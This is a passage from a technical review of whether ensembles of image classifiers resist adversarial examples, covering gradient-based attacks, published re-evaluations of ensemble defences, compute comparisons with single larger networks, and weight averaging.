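F(x) = (1/K) Σₖ fₖ(x)

is itself a differentiable function of the picture, so the attacker can compute its gradient and run PGD on it. The perturbation doesn't have to transfer from one member to another. It only has to give some wrong class a higher average probability than the correct one.

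Suppose three members under attack assign probabilities of 0.05, 0.52 and 0.55 to the correct label, and 0.93, 0.30 and 0.25 to one wrong label. Two of the three still classify the picture correctly, but an ensemble that averages the probabilities gets it wrong, with 0.37 for the correct label and 0.49 for the wrong one. Low transfer between members is therefore weak evidence that the ensemble as a whole is robust. Yang and colleagues, for example, measured transfer of 3–6% for DVERGE using adversarial examples built on one member at a time.

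Disagreement between the members can still slow the attack. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. This is partly real protection, because a shared perturbation is weaker against each member. Very confident members also slow the attack, but they don't make the ensemble safer. As in joint training, each member's gradient is weighted in proportion to the probability that member assigns to the correct label. An extremely confident member therefore has the largest weight, but its own gradient is close to zero, so the attacker learns little about the member they most need to fool.

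### Combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They tested three combinations:

- Feature squeezing classifies the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the picture if the predictions differ too much.
- An ensemble of specialists has one network that knows all ten digits and others that each know only some of them. Low agreement is a sign of an attack.
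- The last combination runs three separately published detectors and rejects a picture if any of them flags it.

The attacker knew each defence. The table gives the average size of the change the attacker needed, as a Euclidean length with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
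| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | Digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

All these changes were small, and He and colleagues concluded that the combinations were not much stronger than their parts. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing appears weaker than colour reduction alone, probably because the search that produced the 0.95 for colour reduction missed smaller changes. A picture that fools the combination will nearly always fool the colour-reduced branch too, so colour reduction alone should not be harder to fool.

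The specialists are the closest of the three to an ordinary ensemble, and fooling them took an 81% larger change than fooling the single network. Some of that increase may be because the attacker had to make every relevant member choose the same randomly selected wrong digit, whereas the figure for the single network appears to come from attacks that could produce any wrong digit.

He and colleagues suspected that transfer between the components made the attacker's job easier. Transfer between the three detectors was very uneven. Examples built to evade either of two detectors also evaded the third 92% and 96% of the time, but examples built to evade the third evaded the other two only 18% and 21% of the time.

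### Three ensembles re-tested in 2020

The combinations that He and colleagues tested all try to detect attacks instead of classifying attacked pictures correctly. A more direct test came from Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one. Three of the thirteen were ensembles, all tested on CIFAR-10:

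| Ensemble | As first reported | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48.4% at a budget of 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% at 0.031 | Under 5% at 0.031 |
| Mixed precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |

ADP rewards ensemble members for favouring different wrong classes. Earlier tests of ADP stopped the attacks too early, after ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so an attack could use the full budget only if every step went in the same direction. Strauss and colleagues' test of ordinary ensembles had the same problem. Larger steps alone lowered ADP's accuracy to 26%, and letting the attack run until it stopped improving lowered it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different type of attack found adversarial examples for the remaining images.

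The original evaluation of ADP was less thorough than its long list of attacks made it look, because several were close variants of PGD and likely to fail together. At a budget of 0.02, ADP scored 30.4%, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues considered this implausible for a method with no adversarial training.

The error-correcting ensemble is based on the codes used in digital communication to recover a message when a few bits have been flipped. Each network answers a yes-or-no question that splits the ten classes into two groups. Every class has its own pattern of correct answers, and the system chooses the class whose pattern is closest to the networks' answers. In principle, it can still choose the right class when a few networks are fooled.

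The defence's designers reported almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. They argued that the defence did not mask gradients, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. But with pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives about 10% on CIFAR-10. The reported accuracy was too high because the code passed the networks' outputs through a numerically unstable chain of exponentials and logarithms that destroyed the gradient. Removing the unstable steps brought accuracy at a budget of 0.031 below 20%, and a more thorough search brought it below 5%.

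The mixed-precision ensemble takes a majority vote among one normal network and two that store their numbers with only a few bits. Tramèr and colleagues did not identify a specific error in its original test, but their attack did more damage with a perturbation budget of 0.031 than the original attack had done with 0.1. Since the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, the original search must have missed most of the adversarial examples. The new attack did this damage even though it targeted the average of the three networks' probabilities rather than their majority vote.

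Tramèr and colleagues note that a flawed test does not prove an idea worthless. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) redesigned the error-correcting ensemble and found it more robust than regular ensembles under adaptive attacks. They also developed a form of adversarial training for it that further increased its robustness.

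### An attack designed for ensembles

In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) argue that even strong general attacks overestimate the robustness of ensembles. Their attack, also called MORA, gives more weight to the members whose outputs would most change the ensemble's decision and ignores members it has already fooled. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at a budget of 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255. The ensembles average their members' probabilities, and the earlier figures come from the ensembles' designers or from reproductions of their results.

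| Ensemble | Clean | Earlier figure | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 92.9% | 29.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| ADP, 8 members | 93.5% | 20.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| GAL, 3 members | 89.4% | 19.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| GAL, 8 members | 92.5% | 56.3% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 92.0% | 47.4% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.7% | 59.6% | 56.7% | 55.6% |

ADP appeared robust almost entirely because the attacks used to test it were weak. About half of the robustness measured for the eight-member GAL ensemble, which penalises similar gradients, was also overestimated, and AutoAttack removed only part of that overestimate. But the eight-member DVERGE ensemble, which trains each member on the weaknesses of the others, lost only 4 points and seems to give real protection at this small budget.

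That protection largely disappears at a budget of 0.02, where Yu and colleagues found accuracy at or near 0% for most of the ensemble defences they tested. The earlier linear example suggests why. In it, averaging K members that share no weaknesses multiplies the budget an attacker needs by √K, or about 2.8 for eight members. Raising that budget from 1/255 to the usual 8/255 would take 64 such members, and real networks do share weaknesses.

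Yu and colleagues also changed how the ensembles combine their members' outputs, which helps to separate real robustness from masking. With averaged probabilities, three-member DVERGE had an earlier figure of 47.4% and a true figure of at most 25.3%. When they averaged the raw scores before converting them to probabilities, the simple test gave 38.3% and MORA gave 36.8%. Averaging probabilities, the rule most ensemble designers have used, therefore made the ensemble less robust but made it look more robust. Majority voting was usually the least robust of the three rules, even though an attacker has to fool at least half the members.

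The results for TRS, which keeps gradients at right angles and smooths the networks, are less informative because Yu and colleagues tested copies that were probably much worse than the originals. They had to train these copies themselves because no trained networks were available. A three-member copy had 14.0% accuracy under PGD at 0.01, compared with the 50.5% reported in *TRS*. MORA reduced the copy's accuracy to 7.6%.

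Earlier evaluations overestimated robustness much less when the ensemble members had also been adversarially trained. For adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles that average their members' probabilities, accuracy under the MORA attack at a perturbation size of 0.03 was only 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points below the earlier figures.

### Do shared gradients explain the failures?

Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Ares*, studied a related defence, in which the system picks one network at random to answer each query instead of averaging them all. They treated attack and defence as a turn-based game. The attacker took one PGD step per round, using the gradient of whichever network the defender had picked, for up to 20 rounds. The budget was 8/255. The table gives the average number of rounds before the attacker won:

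| Networks | Rounds |
|---|---|
| One, ordinary training | 2.2–2.4 |
| Three designs, ordinary training | 4.6 |
| Three designs, two ordinary and one adversarially trained | 5.4–5.7 |
| Three designs, one ordinary and two adversarially trained | 6.8–6.9 |
| One, adversarially trained | 8.1–8.5 |
| Three designs, adversarially trained | 9.7 |

Varying the designs slowed the attacker, but less than adversarial training did, and each ordinary network in the ensemble was a weak point. The table understates the value of adversarial training because the averages cover only successful attacks. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 51.6% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, which means many attacks on it would have failed.

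Ahmed and colleagues attribute the failure to the networks having similar loss gradients. They compared a ResNet-18 with a VGG11, an older and quite different design, and found cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.97 between their loss gradients, where 1 means the same direction. If they are right, an attacker can nearly always use a gradient from one network against another.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Each experiment used a single picture. According to its description, the table also compares the total change made to the picture, not the gradient at each step, and two totals that share most of their steps will be similar whichever networks produced them. Nearly identical gradients would also be hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that plain repeated FGSM transferred modestly from a ResNet-50 to a VGG-16.

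Ahmed and colleagues suggest training the networks to have different gradients. GAL does this, but it still failed in the MORA experiments. Shared gradients may make ordinary ensembles easier to attack, but an attacker can also defeat an ensemble whose gradients differ.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024 a new defence appeared to match the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined predictions from different layers of one ResNet-152. This is an ensemble only in a loose sense, because the members share most of their weights. But it depends on the same hope, that a perturbation which fools the final output will not fool all the other members. It works as follows:

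1. Make copies of the picture at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4. Add random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour, and give the network all the copies at once.
2. Attach a small classifier to each of many layers, so that each layer gives every class a score.
3. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that no layer dominates by using larger numbers. Then subtract from each class the highest score that any layer now gives it.
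4. For each class, take one of the highest remaining scores, the third highest in the released code, instead of the average.

The last two steps, called CrossMax, are meant to stop one fooled and overconfident layer from determining the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%. They also found that attacks on the network changed pictures in ways people could interpret, such as adding recognisable parts of the target class. Adversarially trained networks often show this property, so it seemed to support the claim.

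Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and tested it on 100 pictures from each dataset. They are a different group from the designers of TRADES. Their results, without adversarial training, were:

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
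| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Best of two adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from building the attack on a copy of the network without CrossMax. Examples built this way worked much better against the full network than examples built with CrossMax in place, so CrossMax was hiding the gradient. If it had made the network robust, examples built without it should have worked less well. The random noise hid the gradient further, and averaging the gradient over many random draws strengthened the attack again.

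Zhang and colleagues also checked the original test by altering the defended network so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then running the original attack on it. The attack found an example for only 60% of the pictures, so it was too weak to measure the defence. The interpretable changes were also poor evidence of robustness, because the network had them and was still not very robust.

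The first version of this re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its attack had a serious error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Stanislav Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it. The table uses the figures from their corrected version. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program to prevent the same error.

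In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. This is consistent with the corrected 13.6% because the networks differ. Both figures are upper limits, and both are far below the original 48%.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the defence, because they change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience mistook an attacked picture of a house for a road and one of the sea for a mountain, as the network had. This evidence is weak because it rests on two pictures and a short list of answers, but Bartoldson and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale with an adversarially trained network. The effect is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because many of the changes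 that Zhang and colleagues show do not resemble anything recognisable.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tested CrossMax on a true ensemble of ten ResNet-18s. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 6/255, they measured 17 times the robust accuracy of ordinary averaging. Zhang and colleagues did not re-test that ensemble, but the same masking probably inflated this result, because it was measured with gradient attacks on the CrossMax output.

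### Re-testing by AI agents

It now seems possible to automate some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. MORA works on a whole family of ensembles with little adjustment, and AI agents can write some attacks from scratch.

The first results from *AutoAdvExBench*, in March 2025, showed that defences in real research code were much harder for agents to break than defences written as textbook exercises. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. A stronger language model broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defences (21%), so success on exercises was a poor guide to success on real code. The best combination of agents later broke 37% of the real defences, and current models would probably do better.

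The benchmark covers many kinds of defence, so it does not show whether ensembles are easier or harder for agents to break than other designs. But the faults in the original ensemble tests were mostly mundane, such as too few steps or unstable arithmetic, and an agent that can run and debug code is well suited to finding them. Designers could use such an agent to check their tests before publishing. An agent's failure to break a defence would still be weak evidence that the defence works, for the same reason that a failed PGD attack is weak evidence.

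### Attackers without the weights

In defence of ensembles, all these attackers have the weights, while many real attackers do not. Ahmed and colleagues argue, about adversarial attacks in general, that a white-box attacker would usually need inside access, and that ordinary computer security is often a more practical way to prevent that than a robust network. This argument is reasonable for a classifier that runs on a company's servers, but it does not help one whose weights are public or that runs on customers' own devices.

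An attacker who doesn't know the weights can still attack an ensemble. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences, including ADP and the error-correcting ensemble, against an adaptive black-box attacker. This attacker has some or all of the training images and can query the defended system for labels. The attacker trains a substitute network on those labels to imitate the defence, then builds adversarial examples on the substitute.

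Mahmood and colleagues measured how much each defence raised accuracy under attack compared with an undefended network. Seven of the nine gained less than 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. This result describes the group as a whole, and a gain of just under 25 points could still be useful. Yang and colleagues' transfer tests are more informative about ADP in particular. At a budget of 0.03, an attacker with only ordinary substitute networks reduced the accuracy of a five-member ADP ensemble to 0%.

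DVERGE kept 55% accuracy in the same test, which gives the reply more support. Keeping the weights secret makes a large difference for this method, but its accuracy halved when the attacker trained substitute models with the same defence.

Those tests date from 2020, and transfer attacks have improved since. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* describes a method that attacks several substitute networks at once to find weaknesses they share. It favours perturbations that are close to the best attack on each substitute and in a region where the loss is flat, so that they still work when the target differs somewhat from the substitutes. DVERGE's 55% would probably be lower against attacks of this kind. Its 83.8% at the smaller budget of 0.01 could fall further before DVERGE lost its advantage over an undefended ensemble.

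## Is an ensemble better than one larger network of equal cost?

An ensemble of two networks takes twice as much computation to run as one network. A fair test therefore compares it with a single network of about twice the size, trained in the same way, but many tests of ensembles omit this comparison.

### What each option costs

If running a network once on a picture takes 1 unit of computation, finding the gradient for the picture takes roughly 1 more, and finding the gradients for both the picture and the weights takes roughly 2 more. An ordinary training step therefore takes 3 units per picture. A seven-step attack takes 7 × 2 = 14. If the network then learns from both the clean and the attacked version, training takes another 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 20.

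The larger network in this comparison is wider, with more channels in each layer. The number of weights and the computation both grow with roughly the square of the width, so widening a network by half multiplies both by about 2.25.

| System | Training, units per picture | Running, units per picture |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 3 | 1 |
| Two ordinary networks | 6 | 2 |
| One adversarially trained network | 20 | 1 |
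| Two adversarially trained networks | 40 | 2 |
| One adversarially trained network, 1.5 times as wide | 45 | 2.25 |

Joint and separate training need the same amount of computation, but separately trained members can learn on different machines at different times. Jointly trained members have to combine their predictions at every step of the attack.

For a classifier in heavy use, the compute needed to run it matters more than the compute needed to train it. Training each member on 64 million pictures, counting repeats, takes about 1.3 billion units of compute. A second member adds 1 unit for every picture the system classifies, so after about 1.3 billion pictures, running that member has taken more compute than training it.

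### Two networks against one of double size

Grefenstette and colleagues made the most direct comparison, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Their basic network was a WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers, a width factor of 10 and about 36 million weights. The double-size control had a width factor of 15. They trained each system for 500,000 updates with three different random seeds and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy at the point in training where each system did best against a weak attack:

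| System | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 95% | 29% | 9% | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 95% | 52% | 38% | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 84% | 46% | 45% | 44% |
| One of double size, adversarially trained | 85% | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Two trained separately | – | – | – | 47% |
| Two trained jointly | 87% | 56% | 52% | 52% |
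| Four trained jointly | 88% | 58% | 52% | – |

The two ordinary networks look fairly robust after five steps of PGD but have almost no accuracy left after 500. Averaging them slows the attack but doesn't stop it. The adversarially trained systems' accuracy barely changes between 20 and 500 steps.

The jointly trained pair beat the double-size network by 5 points under attack and 2 points on clean images, although the larger network had slightly more weights. The separately trained pair only matched the larger network.

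A five-point lead is large for adversarial training. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained single WideResNets of twelve sizes on CIFAR-10 and tested them with a stronger set of attacks based on AutoAttack. The WideResNet-28-10 had 50.8% robust accuracy, which varied by about 0.2 points between runs. Increasing its width factor from 10 to 15 raised this to 51.8%. The largest network, with about seven times as many weights as the WideResNet-28-10, reached 53.2%. If the jointly trained pair's lead is real, adding a second network is a far better use of compute than widening the first.

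Four jointly trained networks had the same accuracy as two against a 20-step PGD attack, but required twice as much compute.

### Members that are weak alone

Grefenstette and colleagues also attacked each member of the four-network ensemble separately, using their strongest attack:

| Network | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
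| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| Ensemble | 87.6% | 49.7% |

The ensemble is 6 points more robust than its best member and 26 points more robust than its worst.

The ensemble's advantage over its members seems to come mostly from classifying more pictures correctly when there is no attack. It keeps 57% of its clean accuracy under attack, and the members keep between 48% and 56% of theirs, so it is only slightly harder to fool on a picture it can classify.

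Specialisation may not be the only reason some members are weak. Joint training barely corrects a member when the others are right, so the fourth network may have stopped learning. That would also explain why four networks did no better than two. Removing the weakest member and testing the other three would help to show whether it is a useful specialist or adds nothing, but Grefenstette and colleagues report no such test.

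### Would a stronger attack close the gap?

Very confident members can hide an ensemble's gradient from PGD, so Grefenstette and colleagues also attacked the four-network ensemble using its members' raw scores instead of their probabilities. They tried following the average loss, the largest loss or the loss of one randomly chosen member. The attack on the average loss worked best, reducing accuracy to 49.7%, and stopped improving after about 100 steps.

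They also changed the ensemble itself to average raw scores, which removes the step most likely to hide the gradient. Accuracy under attack was 48.7%, 1 point lower. Severe gradient masking would probably have produced a much larger drop.

These checks did not cover the most important comparison, between the jointly trained pair and the double-size network. If the pair lost 2 or 3 points of accuracy under the stronger attack and the single network lost none, the pair's lead would roughly halve. But single networks also lose accuracy under stronger attacks. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, a network given standard adversarial training fell from 53.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD to 50.8% under the full set of attacks. A much larger single network, trained with a different loss, fell from 71.1% under 20-step PGD to 60.6%. The pair would probably still lead under the stronger attack, but the size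 of its lead is uncertain.

A test to current standards would run AutoAttack on every system, with Croce and Hein's 100 iterations for each white-box run, and add an attack built for ensembles, such as MORA. It would also use a separate set of images to choose the best training checkpoint. Grefenstette and colleagues used the test set for this, which slightly inflates the results of every system in the table. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of their experiment that meets these standards.

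A repeat of the experiment would also need to use newer training methods. By 2021 a single WideResNet-28-10 could reach 54.4% accuracy under stronger attacks than the ones that left the jointly trained pair at 52%. Joint training might add 5 points to the newer methods too, or it might add little because they have already fixed the weakness it addresses.

### Later comparisons on CIFAR-10

In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained two WideResNet-28-10s separately with TRADES and averaged their predictions. This raised robust accuracy by only 1.3 points, from 54.4% for one network to 55.7%. A single WideResNet-34-20 had the same robust accuracy as the pair but about two and a half times as many weights, so here even separately trained networks used weights more efficiently than one larger network.

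*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) compares three systems of similar size: five ResNet-18s added one at a time, five ResNet-18s trained together, and one ResNet-152 with slightly more weights. Adding the networks one at a time gave the best clean and robust accuracy, which supports ensembles but not joint training. An earlier boosting method, from *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021), was designed to cut training time by training small networks briefly and combining them. It was less accurate than margin boosting in the 2022 comparison.

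An ensemble may help partly by improving clean accuracy. In *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020), eight networks trained against L2 attacks with a budget of 0.22 together matched the robust accuracy of one trained with a budget of 0.5, with 6.4% higher clean accuracy. But the ensemble took eight times as much compute to run, and a single larger network using the same compute might also have gained clean accuracy.

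### Splitting a fixed budget

A developer can divide the computation of one network among several smaller ones instead of adding a second network. This works only if small networks are nearly as robust as large ones. Figures in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) suggest that they can be. Cutting the computation of an adversarially trained network by about three quarters lowered robust accuracy from 51.8% to 50.7% for a large design, and from 50.1% to 48.1% for a smaller one. Four of the reduced networks would need about as much computation as the original, so averaging them would have to add only 1 to 2 points to match its robust accuracy. That is close to what Rebuffi and colleagues gained from averaging two networks.

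Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, built an ensemble of this kind by pruning, which deletes a network's less important weights. They pruned one adversarially trained ResNet-18 in several ways, using different measures of importance and different parts of the training data, and then trained the pruned copies together. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| System | Share of the original weights | Clean | AutoAttack |
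|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 100% | 87.1% | 48.0% |
| Best single pruned network | 20% | 83.8% | 45.4% |
| Ensemble of pruned copies | 20% | 86.1% | 48.1% |
| Ensemble of pruned copies | 50% | 86.2% | 52.4% |

At equal size, the ensemble was 2.8 points more robust than the best single pruned network. With a different architecture, VGG-16, its lead was 1.8 points.

The 52.4% figure warrants more caution. To save time, the system runs its members one by one and stops when the prediction seems secure. Turning this feature off lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 50.8%. There is no obvious reason why running fewer members would make a system more robust, and gradient-based attacks have difficulty handling a stopping rule, so part of the gain may be gradient masking. An attack designed around the stopping rule would settle this. The original network was also a modest baseline, since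 Rebuffi and colleagues reached 52.3% with a full ResNet-18 under a comparable set of attacks.

Theory gives less reason to split a network. It mostly concerns random feature models, which compute

h(x) = (1/√D) Σᵢ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x)

where the D features φ(ωᵢ, x) are random and fixed, and training sets only the weights θᵢ. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that if several models share a fixed total number of features equally, their average never has a lower expected error than one model with all the features. The proof assumes that the penalty on large weights has its best value. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied models with more features than training examples and little or no such penalty. They found that an ensemble and one model with the same total number of features make nearly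 identical predictions.

Experiments on real networks have given conflicting results. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that one larger network could reproduce an ensemble's gains in accuracy and in robustness to natural changes in the data. Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov found in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) that an ensemble of sixteen thin WideResNets reached 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.6% for one WideResNet-28-10 with the same total number of weights.

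None of this work deals with adversarial attacks. The theorems also assume that ensemble members learn independently, so they do not directly apply to joint training, the one method that clearly beat the larger network in Grefenstette and colleagues' experiment.

### ImageNet and newer designs

No published study appears to compare an adversarially trained ensemble with a single network that uses the same amount of computation on ImageNet under strong attacks. The single networks would be hard to outperform. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes to modern designs considerably improve robustness. The most important was to replace the first layer, which cuts the picture into patches, with a short series of convolutions. Their modified ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, was the most robust to L∞ attacks at several model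 sizes and amounts of computation. Changes like this add little computation, so a developer should make them before adding a second network.

The closest recent evidence comes from systems that answer questions about pictures. These pass a picture through a vision encoder, a network that turns it into numbers for a language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests systems with several encoders, including a pair of large adversarially trained ones, and finds that the least robust encoder limits the whole system's robustness. Grefenstette and colleagues' ensemble, by contrast, was twice as robust as its weakest member. Its members were trained together, and it averaged their class probabilities, so the other members could outweigh one bad prediction. A language model that receives every encoder's output has no such averaging step.

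Another design, the sparse mixture of experts, adds weights without adding much computation. A layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small gating network picks one or two of them for each picture:

F(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · eᵢ(x)

Here eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its weight, which is zero for every expert the gate does not pick. The network runs only the experts the gate picks, whereas an ensemble runs all its members. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) found such networks more robust on ImageNet than ordinary networks that use the same computation.

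Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, added experts to adversarially trained ResNets on CIFAR-100. One expert layer late in the network improved accuracy under PGD and Auto-PGD, and two experts per image worked better than one. Robustness fell with more than about eight experts, perhaps because each then received too few images. With one training method, the gate sent most images to a few experts, which received most of the adversarial training. Some of these experts were more robust alone than the full system.

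Those results need a stronger test, because Pavlitska and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, which may have missed adversarial examples. A small change to the image can make the gate switch experts, and the gradient does not indicate when this will happen.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Averaging the weights of several networks produces one network, which costs no more to run than any of the originals. It can approximate an ensemble if the networks are similar enough. Suppose the weights θ₁ to θ_K all lie close to their average θ̄. Then

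f(x; θₖ) ≈ f(x; θ̄) + ∇f · (θₖ − θ̄)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The differences θₖ − θ̄ add up to zero, so the average of the K predictions is approximately f(x; θ̄), the prediction of the averaged network.

The usual method keeps a moving average of the weights during a single training run. After each update to the weights θ, the average θ′ is updated as θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ. With τ = 0.9975, the average covers roughly the last 400 updates. This raised the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 from 50.8% to 52.3%, a larger gain than they got from increasing the network's width factor from 10 to 15. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than the original.

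Rebuffi and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging in networks trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another:

| System | Robust accuracy | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 52.5% | 1 |
| Two networks, predictions averaged | 56.4% | 2 |
| One network, weights averaged during training | 57.5% | 1 |

Weight averaging did better than the ensemble while needing half the computation to run. The proposed explanation is that a network keeps changing which images it gets wrong during training, even when its overall accuracy is steady. On 10,000 test images, each of three snapshots from one run made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. Weight averaging helps less when robust accuracy falls late in training, because the average then includes worse versions of the network. The comparison leaves out an ensemble of two weight-averaged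 networks, which might do better than either method alone.

The weights of independently trained networks usually differ too much to average. One network may detect edges with its first unit and colours with its second, while another does the reverse. Averaging their weights would give two units that each partly detect edges and partly detect colours. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) averaged the weights of an ordinary and an adversarially trained vision transformer on ImageNet, and both clean and robust accuracy dropped at once.

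One study trained a single transformer with two settings, one for clean images and one for attacked images, which differed in only 768 of its 86 million weights. Averaging the two versions of those weights in different proportions gave a smooth trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Averaging the two settings' predictions instead gave a somewhat better trade-off but required running the network twice.

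A "model soup" averages the weights of networks fine-tuned from the same starting point. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) started from a network trained against L∞ attacks and briefly fine-tuned copies against either L2 attacks or L1 attacks, the latter of which limit the sum of the changes to all pixel values. They then combined the weights as θ = Σᵢ wᵢθᵢ, with the wᵢ adding up to 1. Changing the wᵢ shifts the balance between the kinds of robustness without further training.

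Soups can also help against a single kind of attack. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of 90% of the original network and 10% of the L2 copy resisted L∞ attacks slightly better than the original. But the best soup withstood all three kinds of attack on only 42.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for one network trained against all three at once. If a developer already knows which attacks to expect, training on them directly gives more robustness for the same compute to run the network.

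## Do diversity and adversarial training add up or compete?

Diversity training lets the members of an ensemble keep non-robust features, as long as each member relies on different ones. Adversarial training teaches every member to ignore such features. Using both may therefore improve robustness by less than the sum of their separate gains, or adding one may undo some of the gain from the other. A few experiments compare the combination with each method alone, and the results depend largely on what the attacker knows.

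### DVERGE with adversarial training

Yang and colleagues added adversarial training to DVERGE, which trains each member on pictures that exploit the other members' weaknesses. Member i minimises the average of

λ · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Lᵢ(x′ⱼ, yₛ) + max over δ of Lᵢ(xₛ + δ, yₛ)

The first part is the DVERGE loss, where x′ⱼ is a picture with label yₛ that carries member j's non-robust features for another class. The second part is the usual adversarial loss on the unaltered picture xₛ. The constant λ, which they set to 1, controls the balance. They tested ensembles of five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, using ordinary substitute networks for the transfer attacks and 50 steps of PGD for the white-box ones:

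| Attack and budget | DVERGE | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 78.6% | 83.4% |
| Transfer, 0.01 | 83.8% | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| Transfer, 0.03 | 55.0% | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| Transfer, 0.07 | 3.2% | 63.3% | 61.7% |
| White-box, 0.01 | 47.7% | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| White-box, 0.02 | 19.0% | 59.5% | 59.2% |
| White-box, 0.03 | 5.2% | 48.5% | 42.2% |
| White-box, 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.2% | 17.2% |

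The combination had 4.8 points higher clean accuracy than adversarial training alone and did better under transfer attacks at every perturbation budget up to 0.06. Against an attacker who had the model's weights, it was ahead at 0.01, level at 0.02 and 6.3 points behind at 0.03. At 0.03, it still makes fewer mistakes overall if the attacker alters less than about 43% of the images.

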